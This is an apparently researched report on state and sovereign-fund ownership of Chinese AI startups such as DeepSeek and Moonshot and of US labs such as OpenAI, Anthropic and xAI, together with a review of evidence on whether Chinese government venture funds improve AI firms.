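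DeepSeek's funding round closed in June 2026 at about 51 billion yuan. Liang put in 20 billion himself, Tencent 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion, and the National AI Industry Investment Fund about 1 billion. *DeepSeek Closes Record $7 Billion-Plus Funding with Unusual Deal Structure* (Yang, Liu and Osawa, 2026) reports the terms, citing two people with direct knowledge of the deal. Commercial investors had to invest through a limited partnership that Liang manages. They got no votes and could not sell for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner. The national AI fund bought its shares directly from DeepSeek, with voting rights and no lock-up.

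The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* noted at the time that Reuters could not immediately verify this. The company register later confirmed part of it. After a change on July 14, it listed two new shareholders, Liang's partnership with 8.52 percent and the national AI fund with 0.28 percent, according to 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026). That fits the reported structure, but the register doesn't record what shareholders have agreed about votes and sales, so the two unnamed people are still the source for those terms.

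The 0.28 percent is easy to check. A listed company called Kairun had invested in DeepSeek through a fund managed by the venture firm Monolith, and it had to disclose the details to its own shareholders. The fund paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265 percent, as HK01's *DeepSeek完成首輪融資後 逾3500億元人民幣估值意外曝光！* (2026) worked out:

2.9 billion ÷ 0.008265 = about 350.9 billion yuan for the whole company

One billion yuan at that valuation buys 0.285 percent. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) puts the AI fund's payment at about 980 million yuan, which gives 0.279 percent. Either way, the register's figure is right, and the state paid the same price per share as everyone else but got better terms.

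### DeepSeek's second round

The 0.28 percent figure was out of date within five months, because DeepSeek raised a further 105.5 billion yuan in the autumn at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan. State investors supplied 27 percent of the new money, compared with 2 percent of the first round, according to *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi's account of reporting by The Information.

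One likely cause is the size of the round. DeepSeek doubled its target partway through, after the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million. Tencent invested 10 billion yuan, the same as before, so much of the rest had to come from new investors. China Mobile and the brokerage CITIC Securities each invested 8 billion.

The new investors again bought into a partnership, which now owns 17.265 percent of DeepSeek. According to 郑, they have no votes either. Liang owns 99 percent of the company that is the partnership's managing partner. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) lists each partner's share of the partnership, and multiplying that share by 17.265 percent gives the partner's indirect share of DeepSeek.

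| State-linked investor | Share of the partnership | Indirect share of DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 1.32% |
| CITIC Securities | 7.65% | 1.32% |
| Fund linked to the insurer China Life | 4.78% | 0.83% |
| China Telecom | 2.87% | 0.50% |
| Fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC | 1.60% | 0.28% |
| Fund of the investment bank CICC and a Hebei steel group | 1.43% | 0.25% |
| CICC's own investment company | 0.48% | 0.08% |

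The total is 4.6 percent, or 4.3 percent without the fund linked to SMIC, the most debatable of the seven.

Zhidongxi reports that the national AI fund invested another 1 billion yuan, but the fund does not appear among the partners, so it probably bought shares directly again. DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 16.447 million to 19.919 million yuan in the round, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). The partnership's 17.265 percent stake accounts for nearly all of the increase. The remainder equals 0.16 percent of the company, which is the stake 1 billion yuan would buy at a valuation of 615.5 billion. Dilution had reduced the fund's earlier stake to 0.23 percent, so it should now hold about 0.39 percent.

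That puts the state-linked share of DeepSeek at roughly 4.7 to 5.0 percent in November 2026, about seventeen times what it was in August. The figure could be too high, because China Mobile, China Telecom and CITIC Securities have private shareholders, whose portions a strict look-through calculation would exclude. It could also be too low, because several state banks hold small amounts from the first round through the national green development fund, and the private funds may contain more state money. The register also shows a further change of investors on November 24, which IT之家's *DeepSeek 关联公司新增增值电信业务* (2026) reported without details.

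### What a vote of 0.39 percent is worth

If each share carries one vote, the national AI fund could not change the result of any shareholder vote, because Liang now controls about 99.6 percent of the votes. His companies manage both partnerships, and he already had all the votes before the outside investment.

CIW nevertheless reads the exception as a sign that anyone doing business with DeepSeek now has two counterparties, Liang and Beijing. This reading has some merit, but the vote adds little to Beijing's influence. The Chinese government can regulate DeepSeek, and buy from it or refuse to, whether or not a state fund owns shares. The Next Web's *China's Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round* (2026), written when the state's semiconductor fund seemed likely to lead the June round, described state backers as usually bringing access to state customers, regulatory protection and a signal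 that a company has become strategically important. A state investor could bring all three with non-voting shares.

A more mundane explanation for the exception is that some state investors may not be allowed to buy shares through somebody else's partnership. 杨 reported that one state investor missed the second round because its own rules barred it from doing so. If the national AI fund has a similar rule, Liang could only sell it shares directly, and ordinary shares come with votes. Such a rule can't apply to all state investors, since China Mobile and China Telecom accepted the partnership.

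The fund's right to sell may be worth more than its vote. DeepSeek is preparing to list in Shanghai, possibly in 2027. If the listing falls through, the commercial investors cannot sell until 2031, but the fund can sell whenever it finds a buyer.

Sun (2026) reported in June that the other investors, who gave up votes, would receive financial information on preferential terms and priority in later rounds. By November, 杨 found that second-round investors had seen little material about DeepSeek and had almost no room to negotiate. DeepSeek also vetted the people behind the funds and rejected one investor whom several fund managers had wanted to bring in. For its 8 billion yuan, China Mobile seems to have received a claim on DeepSeek's profits, and perhaps some goodwill, on the same terms as private companies.

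### StepFun and MiniMax

Of the five, StepFun probably has the closest ties to a single city, and its state share is unknown. In January 2026 it raised money from China Life and a group of Shanghai state investors, including Pudong Venture Capital. It converted to a joint-stock company in April and dismantled its offshore parent structure at about the same time. The register that WireScreen holds was filed before the conversion and shows the founder, Jiang Daxin, with 99 percent of the Chinese company.

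That 99 percent is weak evidence of who owned StepFun. Tencent and several venture firms had invested by then, and when a group has a parent abroad, such investors usually hold their shares in the parent, so the founder is almost the only name on the Chinese register. The rebuilt register should list those investors and the Shanghai funds as shareholders of the same company. StepFun is reportedly preparing a Hong Kong listing, which would require a prospectus that, like Zhipu's, discloses the state's holdings.

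By contrast, the ownership figures for MiniMax, also from Shanghai, cover the whole group, because its overseas parent company listed in Hong Kong on January 9, 2026. WireScreen gives no state share for MiniMax. This is stronger evidence that the state owns none of it than a Chinese register showing no state investors would be, because that register omits holdings abroad. A state fund could still hold a stake too small to appear among the main shareholders. It could have bought some of the new shares and convertible debt that MiniMax sold to raise HK$16 billion in July 2026, or bought shares on the open market.

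### The five compared

| Company | State share | Founder's position | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (listed company) | 4.9% government bodies, plus 3.5% Tsinghua University | 30.2%, eight shareholders acting together | January 2026 | Prospectus, in WireScreen |
| Moonshot (Beijing company) | 18.1%, eighteen government bodies | 51.8% | August 2026 | WireScreen |
| DeepSeek (Hangzhou company) | 0.28%, with votes | 81.6%, and nearly all votes | August 2026 | WireScreen |
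| DeepSeek (Hangzhou company) | About 4.7–5.0%, of which about 0.39% with votes | 67.4%, and nearly all votes | November 2026 | Calculated from 杨, 郑 and IT之家 |
| StepFun (Shanghai company) | Shanghai state investors, percentage unknown | 99% on an outdated register | Before April 2026 | WireScreen |
| MiniMax (listed group) | None given | 22.7% of shares (July), 72.1% of votes (January) | 2026 | WireScreen |

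The rows measure slightly different things. Moonshot's 18.1 percent comes from tracing every ownership chain back to a government body, whereas the November figure for DeepSeek counts the whole stake of any company that the state controls or largely owns. Moonshot's share would be higher under the method used for DeepSeek, but at most 28 percent.

### Founders and technology companies

Where the figures are known, founders hold far more than the state. Liang's share of DeepSeek fell to 67.4 percent in November, according to registry filings reported in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). The drop from 81.65 percent is exactly what the new shares would cause if he bought none of them, and he lost no votes. Yang holds a majority of Moonshot's Beijing company. Yan Junjie owns less than a quarter of MiniMax's shares but controls the company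 through a class of shares with extra votes.

Large technology companies are the other main owners. Tencent has invested in all five and Alibaba in three, though both sell competing models. Alibaba is MiniMax's largest outside shareholder, with 12.6 percent. Reports of its stake in Moonshot range from the mid-teens to 36 percent. Moonshot has never confirmed a figure, so it is unclear whether Alibaba or the state owns more of it.

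At DeepSeek, two private companies, Tencent and CATL, together own more than all the state-linked investors. Tencent invested 10 billion yuan in each of the two rounds, which should give it about 4.0 percent of the company now, and CATL's investment should give it about 2.8 percent. Over both rounds, technology companies supplied 41.9 percent of the money, venture and private equity firms 26.5 percent, state investors 18.8 percent and Liang 12.8 percent, according to 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek第二輪千億融資細節曝光！騰訊寧王領跑 吸引30家投資人入場*.

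Tencent's stake also shows how a look-through calculation can mislead. WireScreen's August records attribute 1.7 percent of DeepSeek to Pony Ma and 1.0 percent to Xu Chenye, two of Tencent's founders, and WireScreen describes this as personal exposure. The total of 2.7 percent is close to the roughly 2.85 percent that Tencent's first 10 billion yuan should have bought. The calculation may have traced Tencent's own stake to a company registered in the founders' names. The same method produced the state's figures, so they could contain similar errors.

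Zhipu is the company where a modest state share could matter most. Its founding group controls 30.2 percent, so it can lose a vote. Government bodies and Tsinghua together hold 8.4 percent, about an eighth of the remaining shares. No public record suggests that they vote together. Tencent, Ant Group and Meituan all invested before the listing, and if they ever disagreed with the founders, the 8.4 percent could decide the vote. The state has a larger share of Moonshot but could not decide a vote there, because the founder has 51.8 percent.

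## Do government venture funds pick and grow better AI firms?

A startup backed by a city fund may do well for several reasons. The fund may have picked a company that would have succeeded anyway, which economists call selection. Its money and help may have made the company grow. Its decision to invest may also have persuaded private investors to join in, which is called signalling. A fund that only selects well earns money for the city, but private investors could probably have found the same company without it.

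The fullest evidence on Chinese AI firms comes from Beraja and colleagues, who compared government and private venture funds. They found that government funds spread their money more widely across the country, backed firms with weaker records that then grew faster, and usually invested before private funds.

### Tracing public money to AI firms

The researchers used Chinese business records to trace the holdings of 1,863 government venture funds through 6,514 intermediate funds to 45,419 firms that made goods or sold services.

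Beraja and colleagues give a figure of $912 billion for the government funds across all industries by mid-2023, but they describe it in one place as the funds' capital and in another as the amount invested. The two can differ a lot because many guidance funds have left money idle.

The researchers identified AI firms by searching the registered business descriptions in 80 million company records for words such as "machine learning", "facial recognition", "big data", "robotics" and "automation". About 1.4 million firms matched. Between 2000 and 2023, government funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 of them, or about $19 million per firm. A Stanford policy brief, SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, mistakenly divides the money among all 1.4 million firms, which would come to less than $200,000 each.

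The keyword search is broad enough that a factory installing robot arms and a company building chatbots would both count as AI firms. Most of the 1.4 million firms probably do little AI work, since the average firm had produced 0.9 software products by the end of 2023.

For comparison, Beraja and colleagues collected data on 331,302 investments by private funds. Government funds put 23 percent of their money into AI firms, a share only slightly higher than private funds' 21 percent.

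### Where the money goes

To compare regions, the researchers divided each province's share of all fund money by its share of China's AI firms. A province with 6 percent of the money and 4 percent of the firms would score 1.5. Government funds were spread roughly in line with AI firms and scored above one mostly in poorer provinces. Private funds scored above one in rich provinces and were almost absent from many poor ones.

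Beraja and colleagues suggest that government funds reach capable founders whom private investors overlook. China restricts where people may settle, so some of these founders cannot move to Beijing or Shanghai, where private investors would notice them. But every province has a government, and local investment requirements keep much of its funds' money in the province, so public money would be just as widely spread even if the poorer provinces had no overlooked founders. The scores also count the size of the funds based in a province, including any money they never invested.

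Firms backed by a government fund from their own area provide better evidence of local knowledge. They had about as much software as other government-backed firms before the investment, but about two more products by 2023, against an average of 19.5. Local officials may have known which founders were good, or they may have helped the firms afterwards with permits and introductions. Neither skill is unique to governments, because firms backed by private funds from their own area had a larger advantage of about five products.

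### Weaker records and faster growth

Beraja and colleagues judged firms by how many software products they had produced. They counted funded firms' products before the first investment and again at the end of 2023. They compared both groups with AI firms that had no venture funding, allowing for province and founding year.

| Lead over AI firms without venture funding | Government-backed | Privately backed |
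|---|---|---|
| Software products before investment | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Software products by the end of 2023 | 7.4 | 17.6 |
| Growth in software products | 530 percentage points | 410 percentage points |

The first row shows how much more software privately backed and government-backed firms had each produced than unfunded firms when they received their money. The researchers conclude from it that privately backed firms had produced three times as much software as government-backed ones, but the gap in totals is smaller. In the subset of firms used for the local comparison, those with any government money averaged 5.6 products before investment and those with any private money averaged 7.2. Firms with both kinds of money count in both averages.

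The growth figures favour government funds partly because their firms started with fewer products. A firm that goes from 1 product to 6 grows by 500 percent, while one that goes from 3 to 15 grows by only 400 percent, despite adding more than twice as many products. Similarly, in the table, the lead over unfunded firms widened by 6.3 products for government-backed firms and by 14.5 for privately backed ones.

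A firm with a weaker software record may still be a strong company, for example if it makes robots. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) found that government funds lean more towards manufacturing than private funds do, and prefer mature firms with more registered capital. The comparison by Beraja and colleagues does not adjust for industry or for a firm's age when it first received funding, so the difference in software records may reflect the type of firm rather than its quality.

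The comparison also can't show whether the money caused the growth. If an official backs a firm because its founder has just hired an excellent engineer, the firm would probably have grown without the city's money. Beraja and colleagues argue that such growth is hard to reconcile with theories in which corruption or bureaucratic bias wastes the money. That is reasonable if they mean outright waste, but a well-connected firm could also grow because its connections bring it customers.

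*Governmental Venture Capital and Startup AI Innovation* (2026) comes closer to measuring an effect of the money. It follows Chinese startups from 2010 to 2019 and compares similar firms before and after they received government or private funding. Government-backed startups later filed significantly more AI patents. The effect was larger where state companies dominate the economy and smaller in more corrupt regions. Patents are an imperfect measure because a startup with a government shareholder has a reason to file them in a field the government favours.

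None of this work compares the gains with the cost. Beraja and colleagues say it would take more evidence to show that the innovation was worth the money, or that other policies would not have achieved more.

### Did the stronger firms turn the state down?

Government funds could back weaker firms because they choose badly or because stronger firms refuse their money. Investment records include only the deals that both sides accepted, so Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2023), in *Investing with the Government*, ran an experiment to find out who wants government money. The "firms" in their paper are managers of venture and private equity funds, not startups.

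In late 2019, the research company Zero2IPO sent the survey to 1,600 fund managers, and 688 replied. Together they managed nearly $1 trillion. Zero2IPO asked each manager to rate 20 invented investors from 1 to 10, assuming that each investor already wanted to work with them. Each investor's profile consisted of randomly chosen statements about its size, location, investment focus and, in some cases, links to a government. To encourage honest answers, Zero2IPO promised to use the managers' ratings to introduce them to real investors.

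Government links were assigned to profiles at random, so any consistent difference in ratings must come from the links. The average rating was 6.4, and a link lowered the rating by 0.11 points on average. This effect is small, about half the size of the increase from having headquarters in Beijing. Colonnelli and colleagues calculate that the average manager would give up nearly $70 million of investment to avoid the link.

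The average combines very different responses. Private managers marked government-linked investors down by 0.17 points, and the best-performing private managers disliked them most. Partly state-owned managers were indifferent. Links to the central government lowered the rating by 0.33 points and links to a province lowered it by 0.11. Links to a local government raised it by 0.11, but this effect could not be distinguished from zero. In a follow-up survey in 2021, managers most often named interference in investment decisions as the main drawback of government investors and support from local government as the main advantage.

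This supports Chinese investment executives' claim to Wei and colleagues that leading venture firms avoid public money with conditions attached. It also means a government can end up with weaker funds without choosing badly. State investors put a disproportionate share of their money into managers with state ownership, which reported median annual returns of 23.5 percent, compared with 31.2 percent for private managers.

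The lesson for AI startups is less clear. Local governments run many of the funds that invest in AI, and the fund managers in the experiment did not mark down links to local governments. Fund managers may also worry about losing their freedom to choose deals, while a startup deciding whether to sell shares to a city has different worries, such as having to open an office there.

### Do private investors follow the state?

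Of the 9,623 AI firms with government money, 4,115 also had money from private venture funds. The government invested first in 71 percent of these 4,115 firms. Beraja and colleagues suggest that private investors treat the government's choice as a signal that a firm is promising, or that it fits the government's plans.

The 71 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it leaves out firms that raised private money and never took any from the state. If strong startups with private backers usually turned down government funds, most firms with both kinds of funding would have started with government money, even if private investors ignored what the government did.

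The researchers' stronger evidence comes from 6,679 firms that had government money before any private money. Private funds later invested in 53 percent of them. The chance depended on how the government money had arrived. Compared with firms that an out-of-town government had backed through an intermediate fund, private investment was more likely by:

- 21 percentage points if a fund from the firm's own area had invested directly
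- 17 points if an out-of-town government fund had invested directly
- 7 points if a government from the firm's own area had invested through another fund

If private investors cared only about the money, it would hardly matter whether the government invested directly or through a fund. But a direct investment shows that officials chose the firm, whereas an indirect one may show only that they chose a fund manager. Private investors also responded more to direct investment in firms with little software. In those firms, a direct investment from the firm's own area raised the chance of private investment by 23 percentage points, compared with 14 points in firms with more software. Signalling would predict this difference, since a signal is most useful when investors have little other information.

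The same figures would appear if both kinds of investor were reacting to the same news. Suppose a startup wins a large hospital as a customer, and the city fund hears first because its office is nearby. The fund invests in March and a private investor in September. The private investor would have invested anyway, but the state appears in the records to have led. News about a particular firm would lead to direct investments more often than indirect ones, so the difference between the two doesn't rule out this explanation. Beraja and colleagues have no record of when news about a firm became known.

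A second rival explanation is that the state invests in firms whose products it will later buy. Chinese government bodies buy about $5.6 billion of AI a year, and earlier research by three of the same economists found that government purchases of facial recognition software stimulated innovation. A private investor who sees a city buy shares in a firm may expect the city to become a customer. Private money would then follow the state because of expected sales rather than because the state's investment revealed the firm's quality. Sales to the government could also explain why government-backed firms produced more software.

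If government purchases were the main reason private investors follow government funds, investment by a firm's own city should attract them much more than investment by another city. The difference is only 4 or 5 points, about the size of the statistical uncertainty, and Beraja and colleagues take this as a sign that local favouritism is not the main cause. But another city can become a customer too, especially if its fund required the startup to open a local office. A proper test would match the investment records with government purchasing contracts, which the study does not do.

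Cheng and colleagues offer a better test of the "same news" explanation. In 2014 China amended its Budget Law, making it harder for local governments to borrow off the books and hand out subsidies. The cities that had relied most on subsidies had to change the most, and they turned to venture investment. For each percentage point higher a city's subsidy rate was before the reform, its government venture investment rose by 0.4 percent. Private venture investment rose too. In early-stage deals, this increase depended mainly on the government's willingness to invest alongside private funds, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to the reassurance a government partner gives.

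A budget reform gives no information about individual startups, so it is unlikely that private investors and governments were just reacting to the same discovery. However, the study covers all industries, and its data are for whole cities, so it can't show that private investors followed the state into a particular firm. Cities may also have bought products from the companies they backed.

Colonnelli and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that investors care whether the state has invested. In a second experiment, 312 investors rated profiles of fictional fund managers. Managers who already had government investors scored 0.65 points higher, against an average rating of 4.3, while a record of high returns added only 0.15 points. The experiment again assigned government investors to profiles at random, so the result cannot come from private and government investors reacting to the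 same news. The investors may have expected a government partner to help with bureaucracy rather than to have good judgement. The experiment also tested how investors choose funds, and they may judge startups differently.

### Fewer new companies

Government funds may also affect founders who never receive their money. Cheng and colleagues found that fewer new firms appeared in the cities that shifted most from subsidies to venture investment. The firms that did appear had more capital, and the cities gained more patents and citations. The researchers think that government funds discourage weaker founders by being more selective than subsidy programmes.

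ECGI's *The Hidden Tradeoff in Public Venture Capital*, an article about a 20-year study of 280 Chinese cities, also links government venture funds to more early-stage investment but fewer new firms. It gives a less positive explanation, suggesting that the funds may crowd out entrepreneurs in industries the government does not favour. If so, a city's AI companies could become stronger while the rest of its economy weakens.

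### Evidence from other countries

Cross-country studies support mixing public and private money. Brander, Du and Hellmann (2015), in *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital*, found that companies with both government and private venture funding raised more than those with only private funding, and much more than those with only government funding. They were also more likely to be acquired or go public, largely because they had more money. Government investors in this sample therefore seem to have helped mainly by increasing the total amount invested.

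*The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2010), an earlier version of the work, covered 21,852 companies in 25 countries that first received venture money between 2000 and 2008. Of those with some government funding, 18.9 percent were successfully sold or listed, against 15.3 percent of those with private funding alone. Companies did better with a moderate share of government money and worse with a large one. The advantage appeared only when governments supported private venture firms, for example with tax credits or matching funds, and not when they owned them. The summary of the published paper does not mention these limits, so they deserve less weight than its main result. If they hold, they count against the direct city investments that Haidian and Xiamen now favour.

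In *Do Development Financial Institutions Create Impact through Venture Capital Investments?*, Andonov, Li and Smeets (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion about signalling. They studied 344 state-backed development institutions, such as the European Investment Fund, and 33,106 venture deals between 1995 and 2021. Companies backed by these institutions grew about as fast as similar companies with ordinary venture investors, but overall they attracted fewer private investors afterwards. Institutions owned by cities, provinces or states did worse than others, which the researchers link to local investment rules and weaker public scrutiny.

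One finding does match the Chinese data. Companies attracted more follow-on money from commercial investors when the institutions invested in them directly instead of through funds. Few of the institutions have the staff and expertise to invest directly, so the better results may come from the more capable institutions.

### Developers of large language models

None of these studies measures the effect of state money on developers of large language models. Beraja and colleagues' investment data end in mid-2023, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun were founded that year. Zhipu was founded in 2019 and could be in the sample, but it would be one firm among 9,623. The patent study ends in 2019 and excludes the core AI industry. Cheng and colleagues' data run to 2024 but cover all industries, and the paper does not report results for model developers.

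The findings may not carry over, because the state did not lead private investors into DeepSeek or into Moonshot's May 2026 round. Elsewhere in Chinese AI, state investors lead some of the largest funding rounds, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. By the time a developer is raising billions of yuan, investors can test its models themselves and hardly need a city fund's backing as evidence that it is promising. They may still value a state shareholder for the customers or political protection it could bring.

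Counting software products would also be a poor way to judge these companies, because a developer that releases one excellent model would score lower than a firm with ten minor applications. Researchers could compare model quality before and after the state invested, but they would have few cases. Of the five leading startups, only MiniMax has no state money on record, so there is only one company to compare the others with.

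## Which foreign governments own part of the American AI laboratories?

Funds from five foreign governments have bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI: the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Oman and Singapore. These governments lack the power that a Chinese city has over a startup it invests in, which the city can also tax, license and ask to move. The companies usually name these investors when a funding round closes but seldom disclose what each one paid. The only published ownership percentage is for GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves. GIC owned about 1 percent of Anthropic in October 2026, after investing more than $4.5 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026).

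### MGX

Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate in the UAE, is the only government with a stake in all three companies. It invests through MGX, a firm it launched in March 2024. The founding partners were Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund with $385 billion in assets, and G42, an Emirati AI company. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, and few state investors have a security official so closely involved in investment decisions.

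Gulf funds had invested in Silicon Valley before, with mixed results. Mubadala and Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) put money into the $93 billion Vision Fund, which the Japanese company SoftBank launched in 2017. One of the fund's largest investments, the office company WeWork, went bankrupt. The Gulf governments now have a further reason to invest. Saudi Arabia wants AI to supply 12 percent of its economic output by 2030, and the UAE wants 40 percent by 2031, according to *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026).

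MGX has also begun to invest outside investors' money. In June 2026 it closed a fund of nearly $50 billion, with capital from sovereign wealth funds in the region, foreign pension funds and other large institutions (Dina, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, 2026). It aims for more than $100 billion in total, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026).

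When this fund buys a stake in a laboratory, Abu Dhabi indirectly owns only part of that stake, but MGX still casts all of the fund's votes if it manages the fund in the usual way. The other sovereign funds that invested in the fund would also indirectly own part of the laboratory, but the laboratory's announcements would mention only MGX.

### OpenAI

In October 2024, MGX joined a $6.6 billion funding round that valued OpenAI at $157 billion. The American venture firm Thrive Capital led the round with $1.25 billion, according to Arabian Business. That bought Thrive 0.8 percent of OpenAI, and MGX probably got less because it did not lead the round.

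In March 2026 MGX was one of six investors leading a round in which OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion (OpenAI 2026). Temasek, Singapore's other big state investor, also took part. But Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank anchored the round, and MGX co-led a portion of only about $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026). MGX shared that portion, which bought 1.2 percent of the company, with at least seven other firms.

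The UAE's role grew again in the autumn. OpenAI had postponed its stock-market listing and wanted $30 billion in the meantime. UAE funds, including MGX, discussed supplying up to a combined $10 billion, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI in US$30 billion round talks with UAE funds, BlackRock* (2026). OpenAI cut its proposed valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion after some investors resisted, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*.

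OpenAI had received the first $11 billion of the round by November 6, from investors including MGX and SoftBank, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*. The same day, TMTPost's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方* reported that a UAE group including MGX would be the round's largest investor, with several billion dollars, while SoftBank and the investment firm Coatue were each discussing investments of several hundred million. By mid-November OpenAI had raised $15 billion, half its original target, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*.

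If the UAE group invested $10 billion, it bought 0.8 percent of OpenAI. Even on generous assumptions, the UAE's purchases in these three rounds total less than 3 percent. MGX may have bought more shares at other times.

OpenAI was also negotiating for more computing capacity from the UAE while raising this money, according to one person Dina cited. G42 is already building a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI as a partner. The UAE could therefore become a large supplier to OpenAI as well as a small shareholder.

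### Anthropic

GIC invested in Anthropic three times in nine months. In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) listed it among the significant investors in a $13 billion round at a valuation of $183 billion. In February 2026, GIC (2026) announced that it and Coatue had led the next round, which raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. According to Anthropic (2026), GIC then co-led the May round of $65 billion at $965 billion, although four American firms ranked above the co-leaders. In *IPO and beyond*, Chong quotes GIC's head of technology investment, who describes a partnership that includes introductions to business leaders and help with expanding abroad, as well as money.

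MGX co-led the February round, and both MGX and Temasek joined the May round. None of the three announcements gives the amount any state fund invested.

The Qatar Investment Authority, a $524 billion sovereign wealth fund, invested in Anthropic in September 2025. The investors in that round together bought 7.1 percent of the company. An equal split among the 22 that Anthropic named would have given each about 0.3 percent, though the lead investors probably took more. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, a Canadian public pension fund, also invested in the round, but it is government-linked only in the loose sense that applies to most public pension funds.

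### xAI, now part of SpaceX

Three Gulf investors helped finance xAI in December 2024: Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Oman Investment Authority and Kingdom Holding, the Saudi investment company of Prince Alwaleed bin Talal. Kingdom Holding is the least clearly a state investor, since a prince's company is not an arm of the government. Qatar's fund invested again in a $10 billion raise that valued xAI at $200 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Blue Owl, xAI Bets Boost Qatar Fund’s $500 Billion US Pledge* (2025).

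HUMAIN, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's PIF, put $3 billion into xAI's $20 billion round in February 2026, and MGX joined the same round. Soon afterwards xAI merged with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and HUMAIN's holding became SpaceX shares. HUMAIN had called itself a "significant" minority shareholder in xAI, but its share of SpaceX is very small. Its $3 billion investment equals 0.17 percent of the $1.77 trillion valuation SpaceX was heading for when it listed in June. Even if HUMAIN's shares had doubled in value by then, it would have owned about a third of one percent.

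The merger also gave stakes in xAI to SpaceX shareholders who had never chosen to invest in it. Two Abu Dhabi holding companies, International Holding Company and Alpha Dhabi, bought SpaceX shares in 2022, when the company made rockets and satellites. If they still hold those shares, they now own a small part of xAI.

### The holdings compared

| Investor | Laboratory | Reported rounds and role | Published share |
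|---|---|---|---|
| MGX (UAE) | OpenAI | October 2024, joined; March 2026, co-led; November 2026, in the largest group | None |
| MGX (UAE) | Anthropic | February 2026, co-led; May 2026, joined | None |
| MGX (UAE) | xAI, now SpaceX | February 2026, joined | None |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | September 2025, joined | None |
| Qatar Investment Authority | xAI, now SpaceX | December 2024 and September 2025, joined | None |
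| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic | September 2025, joined; February 2026, led with Coatue; May 2026, co-led | About 1% |
| Temasek (Singapore) | OpenAI | March 2026, joined | None |
| Temasek (Singapore) | Anthropic | May 2026, joined | None |
| HUMAIN (Saudi Arabia) | xAI, now SpaceX | February 2026, invested $3 billion | None |
| Oman Investment Authority | xAI, now SpaceX | December 2024, joined | None |
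| Kingdom Holding (Saudi Arabia) | xAI, now SpaceX | December 2024, joined | None |

GIC's 1 percent figure also depends on which shares are counted. Bloomberg valued its stake at about $15 billion at the listing price of $83, which is about 181 million shares. That is 1.4 percent of the roughly 13.1 billion Anthropic shares in issue, or 1.0 percent of about 18 billion if the count includes shares that convertible notes and staff awards may later become. Press reports put Amazon's stake at 14.7 percent using the 13.1 billion count, so the two published percentages are not directly comparable.

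### Anthropic's change of course on Gulf money

In 2024 Anthropic ruled out Saudi investment in a funding round, citing national security, according to unnamed sources in NBC New York's *Middle Eastern funds are plowing billions of dollars into hottest AI startups*. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) describes a refusal that covered the whole region and rested on moral as well as security grounds. The narrower account fits the record better, because Mubadala had already invested in Anthropic when NBC New York's article appeared.

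Anthropic changed its policy on Gulf investment in 2025. In July, Wired published parts of a message in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He argued that the Middle East had at least $100 billion to invest and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without that money. Rivals were already working closely with Gulf governments, which put Anthropic at a disadvantage. Amodei still opposed building large training clusters in the region, because that would give authoritarian governments control over part of AI's supply chain. He thought a purely financial investment was different, though he conceded that it would probably enrich dictators. Qatar's fund joined Anthropic's next funding round two months later.

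Critics of the decision have a strong argument about the profits. A fund that bought at February's valuation of $380 billion and held until the listing more than tripled its investment in nine months, even after dilution. Much of that gain belongs to governments that Amodei himself described as authoritarian, and the security adviser of one of them chairs MGX.

A financial investor can also gain influence without formal rights if the company expects to need the investor's money again. Amodei acknowledged this risk in his message and proposed that Anthropic take the money it could get without further conditions and refuse any conditions that came later. How firmly the company would refuse depends on how badly it needs the money.

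Anthropic has so far needed the Gulf funds' money less than Dario Amodei feared, and could probably have done without it. At the end of June 2026 the company still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly as much as it had ever raised, according to the newsletter thezvi's detailed review of its prospectus. This was far from obvious in the summer of 2025, when annualised revenue was about $5 billion. A company that plans to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing needs suppliers to believe that it can pay.

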